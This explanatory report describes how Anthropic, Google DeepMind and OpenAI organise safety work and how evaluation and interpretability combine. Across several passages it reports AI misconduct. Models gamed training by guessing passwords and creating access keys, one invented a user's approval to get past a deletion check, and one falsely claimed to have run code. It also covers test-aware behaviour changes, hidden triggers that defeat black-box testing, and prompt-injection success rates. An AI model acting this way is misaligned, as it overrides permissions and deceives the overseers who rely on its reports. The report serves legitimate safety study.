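# How frontier AI developers organise their safety teams, and how evaluation and interpretability work together

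## The kinds of safety work and the terms used

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. Their main products are large language models, which are neural networks that read and write text and increasingly act as agents, running programs and using websites on someone's behalf. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called the network's weights. Because nobody writes out the rules the network follows, the engineers then have to find out what they have made. A large part of safety work is studying the network in this way, and the rest is deciding what to do about the findings.

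Five kinds of work share the job.

| Kind of work | The question | Access it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | How could someone make this model, or the protections around it, fail? | Outputs, often through the same interface a customer has | A working attack and its success rate |
| Preparedness | Could the model contribute to catastrophic harm, and what protections must follow? | Outputs, preferably from a version that does not refuse | A score to set against a threshold |
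| Alignment science | Does the model pursue the aims its developer intends? | Outputs, written reasoning, training data and training tasks | Papers, audits, changes to training |
| Interpretability | Which internal computations explain what the model did? | Weights and internal states | Papers, and tools for reading the network |
| Safeguards | Is someone misusing the model, or is the model doing damage, right now? | User traffic | Classifiers, monitors and account rules |

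These terms describe kinds of work, which companies divide among their teams differently. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's term for both a team and its work, but the work itself is common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the independent evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve developers with published safety policies. Nine of these policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add protections.

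### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos 5.1 is a convenient example. Anthropic released it in September 2026 and version 5.2 in November. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is about two hundred pages long.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of text. Anthropic pretrained Mythos 5.1 on filtered text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. Red-teamers have little to attack at this stage, because the network only continues text and does not yet behave as an assistant. Interpretability researchers can already get results, though. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared checkpoints of Olmo, a family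 of open models, and found that the pretrained network already had an internal signal for being tested.

Post-training turns the network into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Alignment science has much to do at this stage because a grader can reward behaviour nobody wanted. Early in the Mythos 5.1 run, staff reading transcripts noticed that some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen and supplied no password. The tasks were rewarding models for guessing common credentials such as "admin" or, in worse cases, for creating new access keys to get past the screen. Anthropic built a separate test and found that every production Claude model guessed at credentials in every trial. An audit then found that around half of the computer-use environments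 encouraged cheating or left an opening for it. The company withdrew those environments from future runs, so the change helps later models more than Mythos 5.1.

When staff read such transcripts, they also read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. For example, if someone asks whether a train that leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes will arrive before 16:00, the model may first write that it arrives at 15:45 and then answer yes.

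Anthropic tests snapshots of the model during post-training, so the two kinds of work overlap. On the preparedness side, the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The first ability crosses one of the company's thresholds, and replacing those experts would have crossed a higher one.

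Red-teaming results depend on the safeguards in use and on the attacker. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, planting hostile instructions in material that the model would read as it worked. Against Fable 5.1, the configuration for general use, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, which fell to 2.05% with an extra layer of detectors switched on. Neither figure measures Fable 5.1 alone, because safety classifiers had diverted 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attack worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A newer version of the same attacker, trained for longer, succeeded 56.87% of the time without the detectors.

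To assess alignment, Anthropic ran an automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1. One model steered it through about 4,100 simulated sessions, some offering chances to misbehave and some imitating routine use. Another model scored the transcripts on several dozen kinds of conduct.

Staff also used Fable 5.1, and monitoring software reviewed their traffic. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered, the model got round a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model invented a quotation from the user to pass it. Alignment researchers want to know what caused this kind of behaviour, while the people who run the safeguards need to block the deletion command.

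At release, safety depends mostly on the safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, but Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser limits for vetted users. Traffic then shows how often the classifiers interfere with use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the next version's safeguards produced about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than Fable 5.1's, and that the company considers them equally robust.

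### Black-box and white-box methods

Most of the work in that story used only text. Such methods are called black-box because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Asking a model the same question in two wordings and comparing the answers is a black-box test. White-box methods also use the model's internals, for instance by recording the network's state while it answers. Papers differ on where training data belongs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts it as part of white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box". The second usage is more useful for comparing methods, since a person can review training data without looking inside the network.

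White-box methods mostly analyse activations. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. The word "bank" produces different lists in "river bank" and "bank robber" because each list also depends on the words before it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists to detect a single property.

The lists are hard to read directly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts because this lets a network hold more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a few active features, each of which may have a readable meaning. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden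 Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Features still need interpreting. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) presents a more direct tool that turns an activation into a description in ordinary words.

### Why the two lines of work grew apart

Interpretability began as something close to basic science. In Amodei's account, researchers studying image models between 2014 and 2020 found neurons that detected cars or wheels, then traced how the car detector drew on the wheel detectors. They succeeded when they found a mechanism that someone could understand, whereas behavioural testers succeeded when they found a new attack or reliably estimated what a model could do. An explanation of how a network plans a rhyme gave a release committee nothing to act on, and Amodei conceded that a gap remained between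 theory and practical value.

Safety policies probably widened the gap between evaluation and interpretability work. Their thresholds mostly describe what a model can do or help someone do, and testers can score that from the model's outputs.

Limited access also kept evaluation and interpretability apart. *Position* (2026) calls behavioural evaluation the dominant class of evidence in AI governance and names outside bodies that produce it, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Outside testers can often only send queries and read replies, so they have little reason to learn how to analyse a model's activations. Developers have a security reason to limit access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), activations and gradients can help an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. Testing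 on the developer's premises reduces this risk.

### Good conduct and conduct for the test

A behavioural test can find a failure without finding its cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a tester who threatens to delete a model and so gets it to explain bomb-making. The tester learns that the threat works, but not which part of the network is responsible.

Passing a test is harder to interpret than failing one, because two models can give identical answers throughout the test and behave differently elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows formally that a finite record of inputs and outputs cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that merely complies under the test conditions.

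How much this matters depends on how often the conditions that change behaviour occur in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model whose behaviour depends on a hidden trigger that is rare in testing and common in deployment. If the trigger appears in a fraction ε of tests, evaluators running m tests can expect to meet it mε times. Their chance of never meeting it is (1 − ε)^m, or roughly e^(−mε). If one session in 10,000 contains the trigger, an audit of 4,100 sessions has an expected count of 0.41 and about a two in three chance of missing it. The paper proves that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk while mε stays bounded. A probe that reads the hidden variable helps, but the sufficient sample size grows with the inverse square of the probe's quality, so halving the quality quadruples it.

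The trigger that worries people most is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that someone is testing it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named two evaluation organisations in its chain of thought and called their scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning planted temptations.

Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which models tend to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a very obvious cue, and peralice calls it tentative, but the gap between the two versions is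 large.

A model might also evade testing by misbehaving very rarely and at random, though the evidence on this is more reassuring. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to take a particular action 1% of the time, and it never did so in 4,000 samples unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a working procedure. A model trying to evade testing therefore seems more likely to rely on cues than on chance.

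### When an internal finding counts as evidence

White-box methods can detect awareness of being evaluated that a model never states. In one audit scenario, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking with a user who had grown dependent on it. The model behaved well, declining to make the user's decisions and pointing them towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, yet Anthropic's natural language autoencoder described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example". This readout does not establish that the model behaved well because it thought it was being graded. Establishing that would require a behavioural test of what the model does when the same signal is absent.

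Awareness doesn't always make the model look better. The same analysis found cases where the model internally treated a scenario as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. A count of aware transcripts therefore doesn't show which way to correct the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Mythos 5.2. A white-box review linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of that model's audit transcripts, against 35% for Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how behaviour changed.

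Some findings about a model's internals can be partly checked against the transcript. In another session, the Mythos 5.1 snapshot rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that in its runs the second version won decisively. It had no tool for running code, so the transcript alone is enough to show that the claim was false. The readout at those words described a model that "never actually ran it", which suggests that the model made up the result and makes an honest mistake less likely. Because the transcript confirms that the model ran nothing, the inference that it made up the result deserves more trust than usual.

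Without such a check, researchers can be misled in several ways. A probe may respond to something that merely accompanies test awareness, such as tidy formatting, and a model that translates activations into prose may make details up, as *Where we are on evaluation awareness* points out. Intervention is a stronger test. For example, amplifying the Golden Gate feature changed what the model wrote, which justified the feature's label.

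Heidari and colleagues measured whether models represented being under test, whether they said so, and what happened when the researchers steered them by altering activations along the probe's direction. The three results diverged. In Olmo, the internal signal strengthened during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, and then held steady, while the effects of steering kept growing at every later stage. Tracking only the signal would have missed those later changes.

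## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI divide the work

Heidari and colleagues measured one model's internal signal, its words and its behaviour side by side. At a large developer, separate teams may take those measurements, and someone has to combine the results. How a company divides the work between its teams therefore affects which problems it notices.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe their teams on research pages and in job advertisements, and many of the reporting lines come from journalists. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reorganised in the summer of 2026, so an advertisement from that spring may describe a team that has since moved. The table shows the latest known structure. Its third column is partly inferred from each team's remit.

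| Team | Remit | What it hands on | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** Alignment | Trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tests whether it is | Training methods and data, alignment assessments | Jan Leike, for at least some staff |
| Interpretability | Explains Claude's behaviour from its internals | Tools and readouts for audits | Unclear |
| Frontier Red Team | Measures the full extent of current capabilities | Capability findings | Unclear; some staff joined the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark |
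| Societal Impacts | Studies how AI affects people | Evidence about real use | Unclear; some staff joined the same institute |
| Safeguards | Builds protections for models in use and maintains user policies | Classifiers, monitors, account rules | Unclear |
| **Google DeepMind:** AGI Safety and Alignment | Works on severe harms from advanced AI | Alignment and control techniques, advice to executives | Rohin Shah leads it; the line above Shah is unclear |
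| Gemini safety work in post-training | Produces safety training data and evaluations | Safer Gemini models, scores for release teams | Post-training management |
| AI responsibility team | Identifies risks in new models, among other work | Risk findings | Google's global affairs organisation, after a move planned for September 2026 |
| **OpenAI:** Safety Systems | Evaluations, safeguards, red-teaming, deployment decisions | Test results, protections, launch advice | Saachi Jain, who reports to Mia Glaese |
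| Leads for cyber, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | Each covers one area of dangerous capability | Capability assessments | Saachi Jain |
| Alignment | Helps train models to follow human values | Training methods | Mia Glaese |

### Anthropic

Anthropic's Alignment team is responsible for alignment training and for evaluation and oversight. In alignment training, researchers develop methods, environments and datasets meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, and work out what persona the assistant should have. In evaluation and oversight, they test whether Claude stays honest and harmless across a wide range of circumstances. The team also investigates misconduct by the models it shapes. Its recent publications include an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

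Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of safety research until May 2024, manages at least part of this work. When Andrea Vallone left OpenAI for the Alignment team in January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* named Leike as Vallone's new manager.

Anthropic also set up a team of three to red-team its own alignment techniques and evaluations, using experiments to show how they could fail (*Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*). The team followed the "Sleeper Agents" paper, in which researchers trained models to deceive and found that the deception survived safety training. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader described a formal duty it later took on, tied to an internal review under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. Both accounts predate the current models,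 so the arrangement may have changed.

Anthropic has a separate Interpretability team, which it wants to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as stated reasoning that differs from what the model is actually doing. These findings have to reach another team before they can affect an alignment assessment. That evidently happens, since the assessment of Mythos 5.1 used natural language autoencoders, which came from the Interpretability team.

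Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests systems to learn the full extent of their capabilities and to anticipate what comes next. This work is closer to preparedness than to attacking safeguards, so the team's name is a little misleading. The Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI and how AI affects them. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Research* page described it as a technical team that worked closely with the Policy and Safeguards teams.

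Since March 2026 some of these people have also belonged to the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* gave its size as around 30 people, who came from the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and the economics team. The institute studies misuse and how humans can keep control of AI systems that improve themselves, among other things. Anthropic still lists the three groups separately on its research pages, so the institute probably spans them and hasn't replaced them.

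Anthropic's Safeguards organisation builds the infrastructure for deployment, implements safety mechanisms and maintains the rules for users. In 2025 Anthropic added a Safeguards Research Team to work on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions), automated red-teaming, and monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. Much of what an outsider would call red-teaming therefore falls under Safeguards. The research team's first leader, Mrinank Sharma, left in February 2026. Sharma wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*.

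#### The staff transfers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). The new group includes some of the company's senior technical team leaders.

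Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) put Anthropic's workforce at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025. A hundred people would have been about 4% of that, and would be a smaller share now if the company has kept growing.

Where the staff came from may matter more than how many there are. Engineers who build training environments are well placed to repair flaws like the ones that rewarded password guessing, probably better placed than safety researchers who see only the transcripts. Amodei's plan includes that sort of repair. Anthropic is strengthening its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data, and assessing significant algorithmic advances for safety and monitorability before using them in training.

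It is less clear how long the change will last. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes the additional staff as technical employees moving to safety-related projects, which are not permanent teams. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model until January, and some of the people it has moved would normally work on that run. Amodei did not say in his announcement whether they will return to it.

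### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), led by Rohin Shah, is the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The rest of Google DeepMind focuses more on less severe harms and less advanced systems, according to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026).

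ASAT has changed shape in under two years. In early 2025 it had two themes, as Shah (2025) explained in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*. AGI alignment included interpretability, and frontier safety covered the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on dangerous capabilities. By July 2026 the team had more specialised sub-teams, which Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) describes:

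- Deep alignment looks for the sources of misalignment in future Gemini models and tries to fix them, preferring techniques whose effects generalise to new situations.
- Alignment stress testing looks for the ways in which a given model might be imperfectly aligned.
- Interpretability staff apply their methods to practical problems. One is model forensics, which means working out why a model did something suspicious, and another is evaluation awareness.
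- Agent control builds protections around the company's own AI agents, on the assumption that some of them may be misaligned.
- Amplified oversight studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, one of its methods, AI systems argue opposing sides so that a human can judge an answer that would be too hard to check alone.

The same team is responsible for frontier safety evaluation. ASAT staff develop their own threat models (accounts of how harm could occur) and evaluations, then use them to advise executives under the Frontier Safety Framework. One of the groups involved is the Frontier Safety Loss of Control team, whose core task is to prepare Google to use potentially misaligned systems internally, according to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind*. Staff who estimate dangers here work alongside those who build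 defences against them.

Much of the safety work on current Gemini models happens in post-training. In early 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety* to organise it. The manager would see that safety data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning arrived on time, check that safety evaluations measured the right problems, and coordinate with the teams that release Gemini. The same person would also manage a portfolio of long-term AGI safety research, and would have to build consensus "without relying on direct authority".

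The two kinds of work are also moving closer together. Shah and Farquhar write that ASAT now focuses more on getting its work into production, and the team expects to spend a growing share of its effort on deep alignment and control. They concede that its older habit of working on future systems has probably made the team late to useful opportunities with present ones.

The chain of command above ASAT changed in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, while Demis Hassabis became Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum* lists Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app among Kavukcuoglu's duties. In 2025, ASAT's leadership team was Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Shane Legg,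 a co-founder of DeepMind, as executive sponsor. It is unclear how much of that arrangement survived the 2026 changes.

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving a different group, a responsibility team of roughly 90 people, out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying and public policy. Despite the headline, this team is not ASAT. Some staff feared that the transfer would weaken the team's independence and its ability to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a concern about access, which seems the most concrete because a reviewer outside the unit that trains a model depends on that unit for early versions and test results. It is not yet known whether access has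 become worse.

Google DeepMind has also used review councils, including a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council under Legg. A council can examine work from several teams, but it depends on the evidence those teams provide. After two changes of structure in one summer, it's hard to tell from outside who now prepares that evidence.

### OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese, who had already been head of alignment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI made the change because faster training and earlier releases were making safety work harder to coordinate. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

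Saachi Jain runs Safety Systems under Glaese. Jain took the job on an interim basis when Johannes Heidecke left, and by August a company spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety". Heidecke's work had covered model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

According to OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* advertisement, Safety Systems is responsible for evaluations, safeguards, red-teaming and deployment decisions. Its research staff have more specialised roles. The *Technical Lead, Safety Research* advertisement describes a team that works on making models behave safely and robustly, and *Researcher, Safety Oversight* describes a team that develops ways for people to keep oversight of frontier models.

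Three more leads report to Jain: one for cybersecurity, one for biological and chemical capabilities, and one for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of models to speed up or carry out AI research. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the August statement in which OpenAI described this arrangement and denied that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI and the Financial Times, which had reported the disbanding, disagree about whether the team still exists but agree that senior staff are responsible for the separate subjects.

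Someone at OpenAI still has to compare risks across subjects. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a single head of preparedness within Safety Systems would develop threat models, run capability evaluations and help to set risk thresholds. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro for the post in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Constantin argued in August that no single team now had an overview of all the subjects. Jain presumably has one, but is also responsible for safeguards, red-teaming and launches, whereas a head of preparedness would have had few other duties.

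At OpenAI, the alignment team helps to train models, and a model policy team develops the model spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, described this division during the legal fight between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He listed preparedness as a separate team, so his account may not match the structure after July. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited Wired's reporting that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

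### Whether the same people train and test

At Anthropic, one team both trains models for alignment and tests them for it. Google DeepMind also keeps the two jobs close, since ASAT contains both deep alignment and stress testing, and the Gemini programme manager's job covers training data as well as evaluations. OpenAI separates them more. Its alignment team helps to train models and its Safety Systems organisation evaluates them, although the Safety Research team inside Safety Systems also works on how models behave. Glaese oversees both groups and is responsible for the training and the testing.

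The argument for combining testing and training work is that many failures come from training. For example, training led a model at Anthropic to guess passwords. A tester who could only report the problem to another department would have taken longer to find the cause.

There are two arguments against having the people who design a training method also evaluate it. They have a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably, and they can make a test less informative by using it too often. Suppose a team adjusts training until the model passes 95 of 100 scenarios. The score then partly measures how well the team fitted the model to those scenarios, and the same model might pass only 80 of 100 new ones.

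Separate managers would reduce the first problem but do little about the second if the trainers can still see the scenarios. Keeping some tests secret from the trainers helps with the second, and a combined team can do that too. The solution therefore depends partly on procedures that an organisation chart would not show. Anthropic's stress-testing group was a sensible answer to the incentive problem, since its researchers succeeded by finding a flaw. Google DeepMind's newer sub-team could serve the same purpose if its findings can delay a model its colleagues helped to train.

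### Where interpretability and safeguards sit

Anthropic is the only one of the three that clearly presents interpretability as a team on the same level as alignment. At Google DeepMind, interpretability is part of ASAT. The best evidence for OpenAI is a 2025 list by Arb Research, which placed interpretability inside Safety Systems, alongside teams for robustness and pretraining safety, and placed alignment outside it. It is uncertain whether this structure survived the reorganisation of July 2026.

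A separate team can continue a long research programme without interruption from release deadlines. An embedded team hears about practical problems sooner, and its leader can ask what each project will do for safety. Shah said in 2025 that members of ASAT could generally choose their own work if they found collaborators and convinced him that the project could plausibly be useful. Managers on the frontier safety side assigned people to tasks somewhat more often.

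The difference in structure seems to have had less effect than one might expect. Anthropic's interpretability researchers increasingly apply their methods to real models, and those at Google DeepMind work on forensics and evaluation awareness. Both groups have therefore moved towards the problems that evaluators bring them.

The place of the teams that build safeguards varies more between companies. OpenAI puts them in Safety Systems, and therefore under a research executive. Anthropic does not list Safeguards among the teams on its research pages, which suggests that most of it is an operational organisation outside research, linked to research by the Safeguards Research Team. Google DeepMind spreads the work out. ASAT's engineers put control systems for agents into production themselves, but for other research they work with product teams to make sure they adopt it correctly.

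Teams that build safeguards can learn from user traffic and deploy fixes quickly when they work close to the product, and they get new methods and early access to models when they work close to research. Chen cited the benefits of being close to research in support of OpenAI's merger, saying that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The risk is that the executive who hears a safety objection is also responsible for shipping the model. Moving safeguards into a product division wouldn't remove that conflict, since product executives also want launches.

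### What outsiders cannot see

The public headcounts measure different things. Kolter said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, while Google's figure of roughly 90 covers the responsibility team but not ASAT. Anthropic's figure of more than 100 counts people who are changing jobs, some of whom will work on computer security. The companies therefore can't be fairly compared by dividing these numbers by their total staff.

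Even people inside the labs have had to guess at the size of their rivals' safety teams. In 2025 Shah thought that Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team than Google DeepMind, and that OpenAI's had been about the same size as Google DeepMind's before people began to leave. Anthropic's research pages list 51 posts from Alignment, 38 from the Frontier Red Team and 35 from Interpretability, but publication counts are also a poor guide to team size, because a team that spends its year repairing training environments may publish very little.

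Compute, which safety researchers need to train test models and run large evaluations, is even harder to observe. Shah wrote in 2025 that a lack of compute was not then holding back any of ASAT's projects, and estimated that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in compute. Shah was recruiting at the time, and the team has since taken on more production work. The estimate does not show what share of Google DeepMind's compute the team received.

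Informal authority may matter most. OpenAI's programme manager for safety gathers views from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff before a launch, but an outsider can't tell whose objection would stop it. Shah guessed that Shah's own views drove about half of ASAT's overall priorities, but called the figure completely made up. That influence came partly from formal authority, and the rest came from persuading colleagues and from their willingness to defer.

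## Separate safety teams or safety inside research: OpenAI's reorganisations

In 2023, OpenAI set up separate safety teams with their own leaders. In July 2026, it put its safety staff under the same vice president as research.

| Team or change | Dates | Stated purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Work out within four years how to make AI much smarter than people follow human intent | Both leaders resigned, and OpenAI folded the work into its wider research |
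| Preparedness | Announced October 2023 | Track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks | OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether it still exists |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Readiness to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI | OpenAI split it up when its head resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Until early 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI dissolved it |
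| Merger of safety and research | July 2026 | Give safety staff an earlier part in decisions about models and launches | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left |

OpenAI's structure always mixed separate and integrated safety work. For much of this time, Safety Systems worked on current models while other teams studied future ones or tested for catastrophic risks. According to PYMNTS, Lilian Weng ran Safety Systems until leaving in 2024 to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and Heidecke took over. Stan counts the 2026 merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

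### The separate teams

The Superalignment team had the most ambitious remit. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of compute to have it work on aligning stronger systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed checking whether that researcher could be trusted by combining behavioural testing with interpretability, using automated searches for problematic behaviour and for problems in the network's internals. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. Other teams would continue to improve the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

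OpenAI promised this effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. All of Fortune's (2024) sources said the team never received anything close to that. One said that nobody had defined how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. Because the promise was based on OpenAI's compute in mid-2023, the allotment would also have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If the total had quadrupled, running the entire allotment at once would have used only 5% of it.

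Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's complaint that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety culture and processes. By late August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder.

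In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI distinguished the problem of aligning superintelligence from the more immediate risk that people would misuse increasingly capable models, and assigned the misuse risk to its new Preparedness team. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* named four subjects: persuasion aimed at individuals, cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help). Aleksander Mądry led the team, which combined capability assessment, evaluations and internal red-teaming.

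In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which tied limits on development and deployment to levels of risk. It also set up a Safety Advisory Group to oversee safety measures and decisions. Preparedness therefore had a formal link to releases, while the Superalignment announcement included none for its team.

AGI Readiness worked on broader questions. Its head, Miles Brundage, focused on the social effects of language models and agents, regulation, and compute governance. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that the economic research group moved under the company's new chief economist and the remaining staff joined other teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment, according to Beecom's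 *Openai Exodus Continues Agi Readiness Advisor Miles Brundage Resigns*. OpenAI disbanded that team in early 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after merging safety and research. According to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026), the newspaper linked the decision to a wider effort to cut secondary projects and said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked staff to prioritise ChatGPT and the company's other central goals. Dent (2026) covered the change under the headline *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

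OpenAI denies the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, and said the leads for the separate subjects all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin published the denial on 18 August.

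Neither side disputes that OpenAI assigned the work to senior staff by subject, so both could be right if they define a team differently. Staff could keep the team's name, share methods and meet every week without a full-time leader of their own.

The new role of Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, is therefore more informative than the name. Adnkronos reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to concentrate on AI that improves itself. If so, Scandinaro went from being responsible for every catastrophic risk to working on one of them. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement, which lists AI self-improvement among its subjects.

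### The argument for integration

Mark Chen's reasons for the merger were faster training and shorter release cycles, and both favour integration. Suppose testers receive a finished model three weeks before launch and discover that it often deceives users about whether it has completed a task. They can recommend a delay or put a filter around the model, but retraining might take longer than three weeks. If they had seen the grading scheme two months earlier, they could have stopped it from rewarding false reports of success. A shorter release cycle leaves time for fewer repairs at the end, so early access becomes more valuable.

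Integration also makes it easier to fix the model, because a tester inside the training organisation may be able to change the training data directly. A tester outside it has to persuade someone there, who has other targets, to spend time and compute on the fix.

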